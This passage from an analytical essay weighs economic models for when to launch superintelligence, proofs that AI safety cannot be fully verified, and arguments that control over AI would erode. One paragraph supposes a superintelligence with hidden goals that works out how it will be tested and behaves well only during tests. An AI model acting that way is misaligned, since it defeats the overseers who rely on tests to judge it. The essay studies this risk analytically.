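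Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best date for people who care only about themselves is eight months away, and they can expect 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth leaves them 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6 percent. In every case in the table, the best date was at least four years later. The reader also noted that the sacrifice achieves nothing if the risk is not falling, so waiting after the risk has reached its floor does not protect future generations from a failed launch.

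People's preferences about their own lives may also differ from those in the model. Häggström imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He expects the person to be incredulous and refuse even 1 percent. He is only guessing, and the very old might answer differently, but Bostrom has no survey on the question either.

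### Waiting on the impersonal view

Bostrom gave future generations far more weight in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which he summarises in a footnote to the new paper. He showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk. The title refers to the good lives forgone with each year of delay, which is an enormous loss but a small one compared with losing the whole future.

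Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

This kind of reasoning worries some people who also care about future generations. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that claim literally, and he now says the same, more strongly, about the 2026 paper.

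Humanity would never actually wait ten million years for one percentage point, because it might go extinct in the meantime. Binder's model, which the economics of delay has to start from on this view, weighs that danger against the progress of safety research. Humanity reaches a good future only if it survives until the launch and the launch succeeds. If h is the yearly background hazard of extinction and P(t) the launch risk after t years, the chance of both is

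e^(−ht) · (1 − P(t))

This chance grows with waiting as long as the probability of a successful launch rises by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard, h. If h is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of success is 50 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. If the launch risk falls towards zero at rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches h/(h + r).

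The table compares the results with Bostrom's for a launch risk that starts at 80 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay with a 0.1% extinction hazard | Launch risk after the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 years | 42 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 14 years | 217 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | none | 470 years | 50% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from replacing an individual's annual risk of death with humanity's annual risk of extinction, which is 25 times smaller here. Slow safety progress was a reason to launch immediately when only people alive now counted, but on the impersonal view it can be a reason to wait for centuries.

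A government that fears for its own survival may assign a higher yearly risk to waiting than humanity as a whole should. Binder notes that sharing safety techniques can therefore backfire. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, and a government sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war. It would launch superintelligence once the risk fell below about 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until it was below 1 percent. A new technique that cut the risk from 12 to 5 percent could then prompt the government to launch immediately, when it would otherwise have launched later and at a lower risk.

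Gan has a similar rule for a laboratory deciding whether to pause. Another month is worthwhile if the knowledge it produces reduces the hazard still ahead by more than existing systems add during that month. That knowledge also makes existing systems safer, so each month of the pause adds less danger than the one before. If each month of research lowers their hazard by 2 percent, a year's pause brings as much exposure as 10.7 months at the initial rate, and an endless pause brings no more than 50 months' worth. This limit helps the case for indefinite postponement, but it holds only if research never stops making existing systems safer. If their hazard cannot fall below some level above zero, total exposure keeps growing without limit as the pause continues.

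### When never launching is best for the long term

In Binder's model, launching superintelligence eventually is better than never launching it, even if the launch risk can't fall below some floor. In the earlier example, where the risk falls from 80 percent and levels off at 40, the best delay is about 40 years, when the risk is just under 41 percent. The conclusion holds even with a floor of 99 percent, because Binder counts only the chance of reaching a good future, and a 1 percent chance is better than none.

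Years without superintelligence surely have some value too, and adding it makes "never" possible. The condition that follows is not Binder's or Bostrom's, though it builds on Binder's model. Let u be the value of a year without superintelligence and V the value of everything that would follow a successful launch. With a constant background hazard h, humanity can expect 1/h more years if it never launches, and those years are worth u/h in total. Launching once the risk has reached its floor f is worth (1 − f)V. Never launching is therefore best if

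(1 − f)V ≤ u/h

Suppose a success would be worth a million times as much as a year without superintelligence, so that V = 1,000,000u.

| Yearly background hazard | Value of never launching | Never launch if the floor is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100u | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000u | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000u | 90% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000u | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000u | any floor |

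If humanity's annual risk of extinction without superintelligence is 0.1 percent, never launching is justified only if the irreducible risk of a launch is even higher than the 97 percent in Bostrom's basic model. At an annual risk of one in a million, humanity can expect to survive a million years without superintelligence, so a launch offers no extra years to weigh against its risk.

The figure of 1 in 870,000 comes from research on natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites it as an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity. If nature were the only danger, a floor of 13 percent would rule out launching. People disagree about the hazard mainly because of the dangers humanity creates, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A war that killed billions would be a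 disaster for people alive now, but it adds to h only if humanity never recovers. One LessWrong reader thought civilisation would probably rebuild after a collapse, and therefore saw no rush from a long-term point of view.

V matters as much as the hazard. If superintelligence would let humanity spread across the galaxy, success might be worth a trillion of today's years rather than a million. Even at the natural hazard, the risk floor would then have to be above 99.9999 percent to justify postponing indefinitely. People who care most about the long-term future therefore have a strong reason to accept a long delay, and almost as strong a reason to oppose giving up superintelligence for good.

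This conclusion could fail if humanity can become safe and reach a comparably good future without superintelligence, because never launching would then be worth much more than u/h. If the chance of that is 50 percent, a risk floor above 50 percent is enough to justify never launching. The hazard could fall gradually. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving it indefinitely.

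Failure might also be worse than extinction. Suppose a failed launch would lead to lasting subjugation or suffering, as bad as a success would be good. If f is the floor on risk and V is the value of success, launching is worth (1 − f)V − fV, which is negative whenever f is above 50 percent, however large V is. If failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, launching has negative value at any floor above 10 percent. Bostrom leaves such outcomes out of his models. A reader who thinks that near-misses in alignment often lead to subjugation or suffering could favour permanent renunciation at quite ordinary levels of risk.

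### Whether stagnation is a catastrophe too

Many people who study existential risk count any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. They therefore don't consider giving up superintelligence a safe choice, even though it leaves things as they are. With V = 1,000,000u and a hazard of 0.1 percent, never launching yields only a thousandth of what a success would bring. By their standard, a humanity that lived peacefully for a thousand years and then died out would have lost almost as much as one killed by its first superintelligence.

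Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition that counts only extinction or an equally complete loss of welfare, but they still find that stagnation can be fatal. In their first model, the yearly hazard depends on the level of technology and never reaches zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and a catastrophe is certain eventually. They point out that returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. In the model, humanity can have a long future only if it reaches a level of technology at which the hazard keeps falling towards zero, and faster growth gets it there sooner.

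The result reverses if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Complete stagnation is then always the safest path, because humanity never runs the dangerous experiments. If humanity is going to run them all anyway, going faster lowers the total risk when doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly hazard, and raises it when the hazard more than doubles. This is because a faster pace increases the yearly hazard but shortens each dangerous stage.

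Superintelligence involves both kinds of danger, because launching it would be a risky experiment that might end other risks. Banning it would not be stagnation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense, since medicine, energy and most other technologies could continue to advance. They say that their result concerns an equal acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, and that slowing one dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may well be safer. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while protective policies and tools improve at a fixed pace, which eliminates the chance humanity had of surviving forever at the slower pace.

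Supporters of a conditional ban also reply that humanity can still launch later if it postpones, whereas a failed launch would leave it no options. If the launch risk falls from 80 to 40 percent over a century, humanity's chance of reaching a good future rises from 20 to 54 percent, even with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. This argument holds while the risk may fall further or people may learn something that would change the decision. It is much weaker once the risk has reached a known floor, because each further year of waiting then adds danger without improving anything. It also fails if the people in charge never lift the ban.

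### How much risk growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of the model with an off switch, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk a society should accept for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. The expected loss from running the AI for a year is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 percent. Under these assumptions, they should keep it running until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

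How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in additional wealth. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before that value reaches ten. People would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time.

Economists often assume that extra wealth loses its value faster than this. In Jones's next case, where risk aversion is twice as high, even infinite wealth would bring only limited satisfaction. People would stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a total risk of 4 percent. With still higher risk aversion, they would accept only 2 percent. If the yearly hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not run the AI at all in any of these cases. Jones made up both hazard rates for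 illustration, so his results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions but don't establish an acceptable level of risk.

The assumption about wealth also matters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where a richer society gives up more consumption for safety because it has more to lose and misses the consumption less. The yearly hazard can therefore rise at first and then fall as the society grows richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Growth then helps humanity survive, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. But they assume that governments choose safety measures well, and acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. Competition between AI developers might be such a failure. They also stress that they are not arguing against strict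 regulation of dangerous technologies, which in their model is the main way growth makes people safer.

Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

Jones's results become less cautious if AI also lowers death rates. In that case, he finds that even people with high risk aversion who care about the distant future may accept large existential risks. Extra consumption matters less to people as they grow richer, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take away. His model and Bostrom's therefore both depend on whether medicine can greatly extend life without superintelligence. If it can't,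 people alive now lose a lot by waiting. If it can provide most of those extra years, superintelligence would mainly add wealth, for which Jones's more risk-averse planners would accept a risk of a few percent at most.

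## Proofs that safety cannot be verified, and what they establish

A risk threshold above which superintelligence should never be launched matters only if the launch risk can't be reduced below it. Some researchers think mathematics rules out such a reduction. Hunt and Yampolskiy hold that nobody can verify what a superintelligent system will do, and several papers claim to prove something close to this. If they are right, more research may not help, because new knowledge can't overturn a valid proof. Most of these papers rely on two theorems about ordinary computer programs, both older than the field of AI.

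### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which by reading the code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which he describes as still open, is false.

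In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halts could always do this correctly. It could then be used to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. Contrary runs forever if Halts reports that the program would stop, and stops if Halts reports that it would run forever.

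Now she gives Contrary its own code. If Contrary stops, Halts must have reported that it would run forever. If it runs forever, Halts must have reported that it would stop. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. Watching a program run does not solve the problem, because an observer can see it stop but cannot prove by waiting that it never will.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, such as doubling whatever number it receives, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

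The proof of Rice's theorem uses the halting problem. To learn whether a program A stops, we can write a new program that runs A and then doubles its own input. This program doubles numbers if A stops and never outputs anything if A runs forever. A perfect test for doubling would therefore reveal whether A stops, and Turing showed that no program can do that for every A. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many instructions it contains, which we can answer by counting.

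### A safety checker that would solve the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to safety. It starts from the best case, in which people have already written down exactly what counts as harm. Containing a superintelligence then requires a checker that takes a program and the state of the world, reports whether running the program would harm anyone, and blocks the program only if it would.

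To show that no perfect checker exists, they describe a program with two steps:

1. Run program A on input B.
2. Run a function that harms humans.

The program reaches the second step only if A stops on input B, so it harms people exactly when A stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program A stops on any input B. No checker can do this, so a perfect harm checker is impossible.

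To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it can harm humans. Predicting its behaviour would then require predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

The proof leaves more room for safety than this conclusion suggests. It treats the first step as harmless because program A runs in isolation. By the same reasoning, a machine that could run any program but could not affect anything outside itself would be safe. The paper objects that isolation gives up the benefits of superintelligence and that even a narrow channel of communication carries some danger.

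The theorem's checker must also allow every harmless program. A checker that blocks all programs keeps people perfectly safe, and so does one that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. The theorem rules out a checker that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one, but people who fear extinction care far more about the first mistake than the second.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

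The standard reply comes from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem concerns a procedure that works for any program, while engineers need to know about the particular program they are going to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers in formal verification have proved mathematically that an entire operating system does what its specification requires.

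CSER accepts that a superintelligence that ran arbitrary programs unpredictably would be subject to the halting problem. But it argues that engineers could design one that avoids this, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It does not conclude that advanced AI will be easy to predict, because a complex program can have consequences that nobody foresaw, even if no theorem rules out foreseeing them.

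AI developers have so far chosen a different design. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that current AI agents combine a language model with a general-purpose computer on which the model can write and run code. They describe a simple agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. For some tools, no procedure can tell for every input whether even this one agent will do harm. A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if the list includes a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass the dangerous code to that program as data.

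This weakens the distinction between particular and arbitrary programs, but the example is less worrying than it sounds, because anyone who reads this agent's code can see the dangerous step and refuse to deploy the agent without knowing which inputs would trigger that step. The theorem is a bigger problem for an agent whose dangerous steps nobody can recognise.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox disputes the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem applies only to traits that depend solely on what a program computes. Two programs can give identical answers but differ in how they compute them, including their speed, memory use and structure. If being "contained" or "moral" depends partly on how a machine works, the theorem doesn't show that the trait is undecidable.

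Fox's point is correct, but it does not make a universal safety checker possible. A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable, and the two-step program ties harm directly to halting without using Rice's theorem. His distinction is more useful to designers, who can require features that a checker can confirm by reading the code, such as the absence of any instruction that opens a network connection.

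### Building only from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment after it is built. They propose starting with a small set of components that have been proved aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This method yields infinitely many different systems, each with a proof of alignment.

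They also want a guarantee that every system will stop. A basic neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, a checker can in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and judge each output. This avoids the halting problem, but an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible values. An agent that uses the network over and over might never stop, so they add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

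The system could check each output as it arises instead of checking every input in advance. A judging program would replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default. If its judgments are correct, the whole system is safe whatever the network inside it produces.

The proposal therefore depends on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main practical difficulty, and that making alignment checkable does not make a system aligned. A judge can easily confirm that a number lies between 0 and 1, but to approve a superintelligence's design for a new factory or drug, it would have to predict the design's effects in the world. This obstacle is serious, but it comes from the difficulty of predicting and defining harm, not from the halting problem.

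### Finite machines, self-modification and supervisors

Real computers have finite memory, so any program running on one eventually either stops or repeats itself, and a checker with enough time could find out which. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that this does not help enough. It accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case the search is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method solves all such problems.

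He also considers a guarantee that would hold for every possible finite machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a program's run as a grid, with time along one side and memory along the other. A finite grid that ends with the program stopping exists only if the program stops, so listing all those statements would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Someone who plans to launch one particular machine doesn't need a guarantee for all of them, unless that machine might turn itself into any of the others.

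Gumbau Mezquita therefore turns to systems that rewrite their own code. He treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and that its effect depends only on what a program does. Under these conditions, no procedure can tell for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status. This result again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping that status.

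He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. This goes further than his proof. A program that learns a new chess opening every day but can output only chess moves never stops changing, yet one short proof covers all its future versions. He could reply that a chess program is not general, but then his conclusion depends on defining generality as unrestricted freedom to self-modify. He notes that the theorem no longer applies if people allow only a small set of changes, which would somewhat reduce the system's ability to improve itself.

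Another of his theorems concerns AI systems that supervise one another. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches monitors only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss a harmful change. A supervisor strong enough to monitor everything would be a general, self-modifying system, and no easier to verify. Adding another supervisor above it repeats the problem, and nothing ever checks the one at the top.

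This argument assumes that a supervisor has to work out for itself everything the system might do. But checking a finished proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple program could instead require the system to supply a proof that each action is safe, and block any action without one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that it would also block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Blocking those actions would make the system less useful but not more dangerous. He also accepts that his theorems cannot show whether any particular system will go wrong.

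### What finite testing can show

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, looks for a verifier that never approves a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one, and runs in reasonable time. She argues that any two of these properties are possible together, but not all three.

One obstacle to verifying safety is computational. Deciding whether a simple neural network's output is acceptable for every input is NP-hard. Under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. For systems that can run any program with unlimited memory, the question is undecidable. Agarwal notes that current language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Existing tools can solve the problem exactly for moderate-sized components, such as a machine's controller, but not for a large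 model.

The other obstacle is that testers can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above some cutoff. The system counts as aligned if the cutoff is at most 0.05. Systems with cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between those two, so testers who never try such a number cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Gumbau Mezquita's construction can produce a series of systems that all pass every test so far and all fail on the next input. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same problem in general terms: if two accounts of a system's alignment predict the same test results, the results cannot show which is true.

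This is a good reason not to treat test scores as proof. But Agarwal's argument about finite testing assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. In her example, someone who can look inside the system can read the cutoff and compare it with 0.05. Developers can also read every number in a neural network, although they understand much less of what they find.

She also trained a small network to keep its output above 0.5 over a square region of inputs. A method that calculates guaranteed limits on the output certified up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive at 64 percent or more. The network was only 95 percent accurate, so some of the shortfall may reflect real errors. The method never issued a false certificate, which makes it a small example of a verifier that stays reliable by returning no answer when it can't prove one.

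### No rulebook for every safe program

Pérez-Acle's theorem, from November 2026, concerns how much such a verifier can achieve. In his set-up, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The rule might be that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

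No verification procedure can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Suppose a program is unsafe if it ever opens a vault. A record of its run can prove that it has opened the vault, but no record of its past behaviour can prove that it never will. If the rule is instead that a program must not reveal a secret, or that it must eventually answer every request, no procedure can identify all the programs that break it or all those that follow it.

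For any reliable rulebook, Pérez-Acle can write a safe program that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it. If it finds any, it opens a vault, which is unsafe. A reliable rulebook can never approve this program, because approval would lead the program to open the vault. The program therefore never opens the vault, and so is safe.

A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole period. No checker that is always right can be much faster, because a program could run such a checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, seven faster checkers each failed against a program written to defeat them, at all eight time limits he tried.

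The checkers did much better on ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, a trial run of 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe programs, a run of 32 steps missed 0.2 percent, and a run of 128 steps missed none. For every checker, there are programs that defeat it, but they were rare in this sample, which shows that an impossibility theorem can hold even when the failures it describes almost never occur. The result is weak evidence about a system with billions of parameters, which is very different from a random list of 24 instructions.

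Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper needs only a list it can check that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program. The Linux operating system uses a checker of this kind, which admits extension programs only if it can prove them safe. For the same reason, a prohibition on superintelligence might end if lifting it required a proof about a single system, but it would never end if lifting it required the ability to verify every possible system.

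### From unverifiable to unsafe

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking the safety of a highly capable system is intractable in the worst case. Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, find a new approach to safety, or accept "irreducible risk". But Yao counts a system as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. By that standard, a risk that nobody can rule out is irreducible even if it is one in a trillion. Worst-case theorems therefore don't establish how likely a catastrophe would be if a system were launched.

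Yao also argues that, among all the ways a system could behave, the safe ones take up zero volume, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But training does not pick behaviours at random, and engineers routinely hit such targets. For example, among all functions with several outputs, those whose outputs add up to exactly 1 also have zero volume, yet many neural networks meet this condition every time because their last step divides each output by the total.

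Rice's theorem applies just as much to spreadsheets and train timetables. No program can find every fault in every spreadsheet, but this doesn't make a given spreadsheet likely to be wrong. Großmann (2026), who is pessimistic about alignment for other reasons too, accepts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

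A simple calculation shows what a high floor would require. Let u be the share of systems that are unsafe among those developers can build, and b the share of unsafe systems that pass every test people will ever devise. If safe systems always pass, the risk of launching a system that has passed is

ub / (ub + 1 − u)

| Share of systems that are unsafe | 1% of unsafe systems pass | 10% pass | 50% pass |
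|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

Bostrom's basic model rules out launching only if the risk cannot be reduced below 97 percent. For the risk to stay that high, nearly all the systems that developers can build must be unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones must pass every test. If 99 percent are unsafe, about a third of those must pass. With 3 percent discounting, the threshold falls to 44 percent, and it is enough for 1 percent of them to pass. The theorems suggest that any practical set of tests will miss some unsafe programs, so the share of unsafe systems that pass may never be exactly zero. But the theorems don't provide an estimate of that share for trained systems, and they don't address how many systems are unsafe, which better training methods could reduce.

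If a reliable method of proving safety sometimes fails to recognise a safe system, this could delay superintelligence for a very long time, but it would not set a minimum risk for the system developers finally launched. Suppose a tenth of the systems they build are safe, and the method can prove this for one in a hundred of those. Developers would then have to build about a thousand systems, on average, to find one that qualified. There would be a minimum risk only if the method failed for every system capable enough to count as superintelligence, and none of these theorems proves that it would.

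Deriving a high floor on risk from these proofs therefore requires a claim about what training produces. Programmers usually write code so that other people can follow it, while training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, whether or not anyone can understand the result. In this respect, trained systems are closer to arbitrary programs than CSER's examples are. A superintelligence with hidden goals might also resemble the programs in the proofs that predict a checker's verdict and do the opposite, since it might work out how people were going to test it and behave well only during the tests. This is the best reason to think that the theorems describe a practical danger. But whether training tends to produce such goals is an empirical question, and the proofs assume a hostile program instead of showing that one will arise.

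The argument also needs a reason why people could not restrict the system enough to check it. They might let it act only with a proof of safety, limit how it changes itself, or isolate it from the internet. Each restriction makes superintelligence less useful. In the models of when to launch, a less useful system lowers the value of success, so a smaller risk is enough to make never launching the better choice. The theorems do not measure the loss of usefulness, which could be small or could be large enough that the system is not worth much risk.

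The proofs understate the difficulty in one respect, because Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle and Agarwal all assume that somebody has already defined safety exactly. Nobody has done this for a system that acts throughout the world. A proof about such a system's code would be only as good as its definition of safety and its assumptions about the world. For example, developers could prove that a system will never send any command on a forbidden list, but the list could still be missing a fatal command.

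## Arguments that control would fail over time

Several researchers think people would eventually lose control of a superintelligence, even if developers could prove it safe at launch, as it learned, rewrote itself and changed the world around it. Their arguments do not depend on Rice's theorem or any other limit on computation. Most of these arguments concern the continuing hazard after launch more than the risk at launch, which affects what they imply for postponement.

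### Kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how people could stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger wants it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
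- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He also considers merging a person and an AI into one being. The AI would keep improving while the brain stayed the same, so he expects the brain to become a bottleneck and eventually lose any role in decisions.

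Yampolskiy thinks explicit control is unsafe because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory, and some people give malicious ones. He also argues that no machine can comply with the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but failing to carry one out isn't necessarily dangerous. A self-driving car could respond to "Disobey!" with an error message without endangering anyone.

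Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions instead of people. Yampolskiy's main example is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that these improved people would have different values from ours, so the system would be serving them and could satisfy us only by changing us until we agreed. Implicit and aligned control lie between the extremes and, in his view, trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

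He claims only that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control, so his standard is certainty. He allows that they might trade some of a system's capability for more control, and that the result could be very beneficial with limited risk. He also accepts that losing control need not lead to an existential catastrophe. Some people would refuse to live under a machine that overruled them, even a benevolent one, but that objection doesn't affect launch risk or continuing hazard, which both measure the chance of catastrophe. The classification alone therefore doesn't support a floor on launch risk or a continuing hazard.

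### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy also makes a stronger claim, that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. He points out that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, and that nobody has done this for the control problem. He therefore wants those who say control is possible to prove it, ideally with a proof that shows how.

This is a sensible rule for deciding what to permit. Regulators do not approve a drug merely because nobody has proved it harmful. The rule is a weaker guide to whether control is possible, since nobody has proved it impossible either. Yampolskiy himself quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is hard but possible. Yudkowsky says that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy also quotes the alignment researcher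 Paul Christiano, who says that early failures to solve a problem are not much evidence of how hard it is.

Yampolskiy supports his claim with limits from other fields, including control theory, where Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of it. People cannot model a mind far more capable than their own, so Yampolskiy concludes that they cannot regulate it. But a regulator has to model only what affects the thing it keeps steady. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without a model of the furniture. The theorem is a serious obstacle if a superintelligence could threaten people in ways they cannot imagine, as Yampolskiy believes, but a smaller one if people can confine it to a few kinds of action.

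If no safe design existed, the minimum risk of launching could be close to 100 percent, higher than almost any threshold for never launching. Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction above 99 percent. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that this number represents his view that control is impossible, just as someone might put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero, so it is not separate evidence for that view.

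### Small risks over long periods

Roman Yampolskiy often compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he says that developers would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it learns, modifies itself and deals with malicious people. He expects defenders to keep up for a while but not indefinitely. The victim of an ordinary hack can recover by getting a new password, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

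Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews about AI risk, including this one, into their premises. They classify his comparison of AI control to a perpetual machine as a definition rather than a fact or a forecast. They also compare his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects people's AI assistants to block attacks by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI is like, but they disagree about how fast it will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

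The comparison with perpetual motion is loose. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that produces more energy than it uses, even for a minute. No known law requires a safe system to become unsafe, and a real system could use outside energy to repair itself. Software can also have bugs and still be safe, as long as none of them are fatal. Remmelt Ellen's essay *Designing for perpetual control* notes that a perpetual motion machine would run down, while a learning machine would keep running but drift away from what its makers intended. Ellen thinks the two problems become more alike the longer the system has to stay safe.

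One reason is that small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is h each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. The table compares two constant annual risks with two that fall over time.

| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 14% | 14% | 14% |
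| 1% at first, halving every decade until it reaches 0.01% | 14% | 21% | 68% |

If the yearly risk is constant, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however small that risk is. If the risk halves every decade without end, the later centuries add almost nothing, and there is an 86 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens. But the decline has to continue, because a risk that settles at one in 10,000 a year looks harmless for a century but becomes the main danger over thousands of years.

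A much slower decline in the yearly risk can also keep the total risk low for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third, and so on. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within a million years is only 13 percent.

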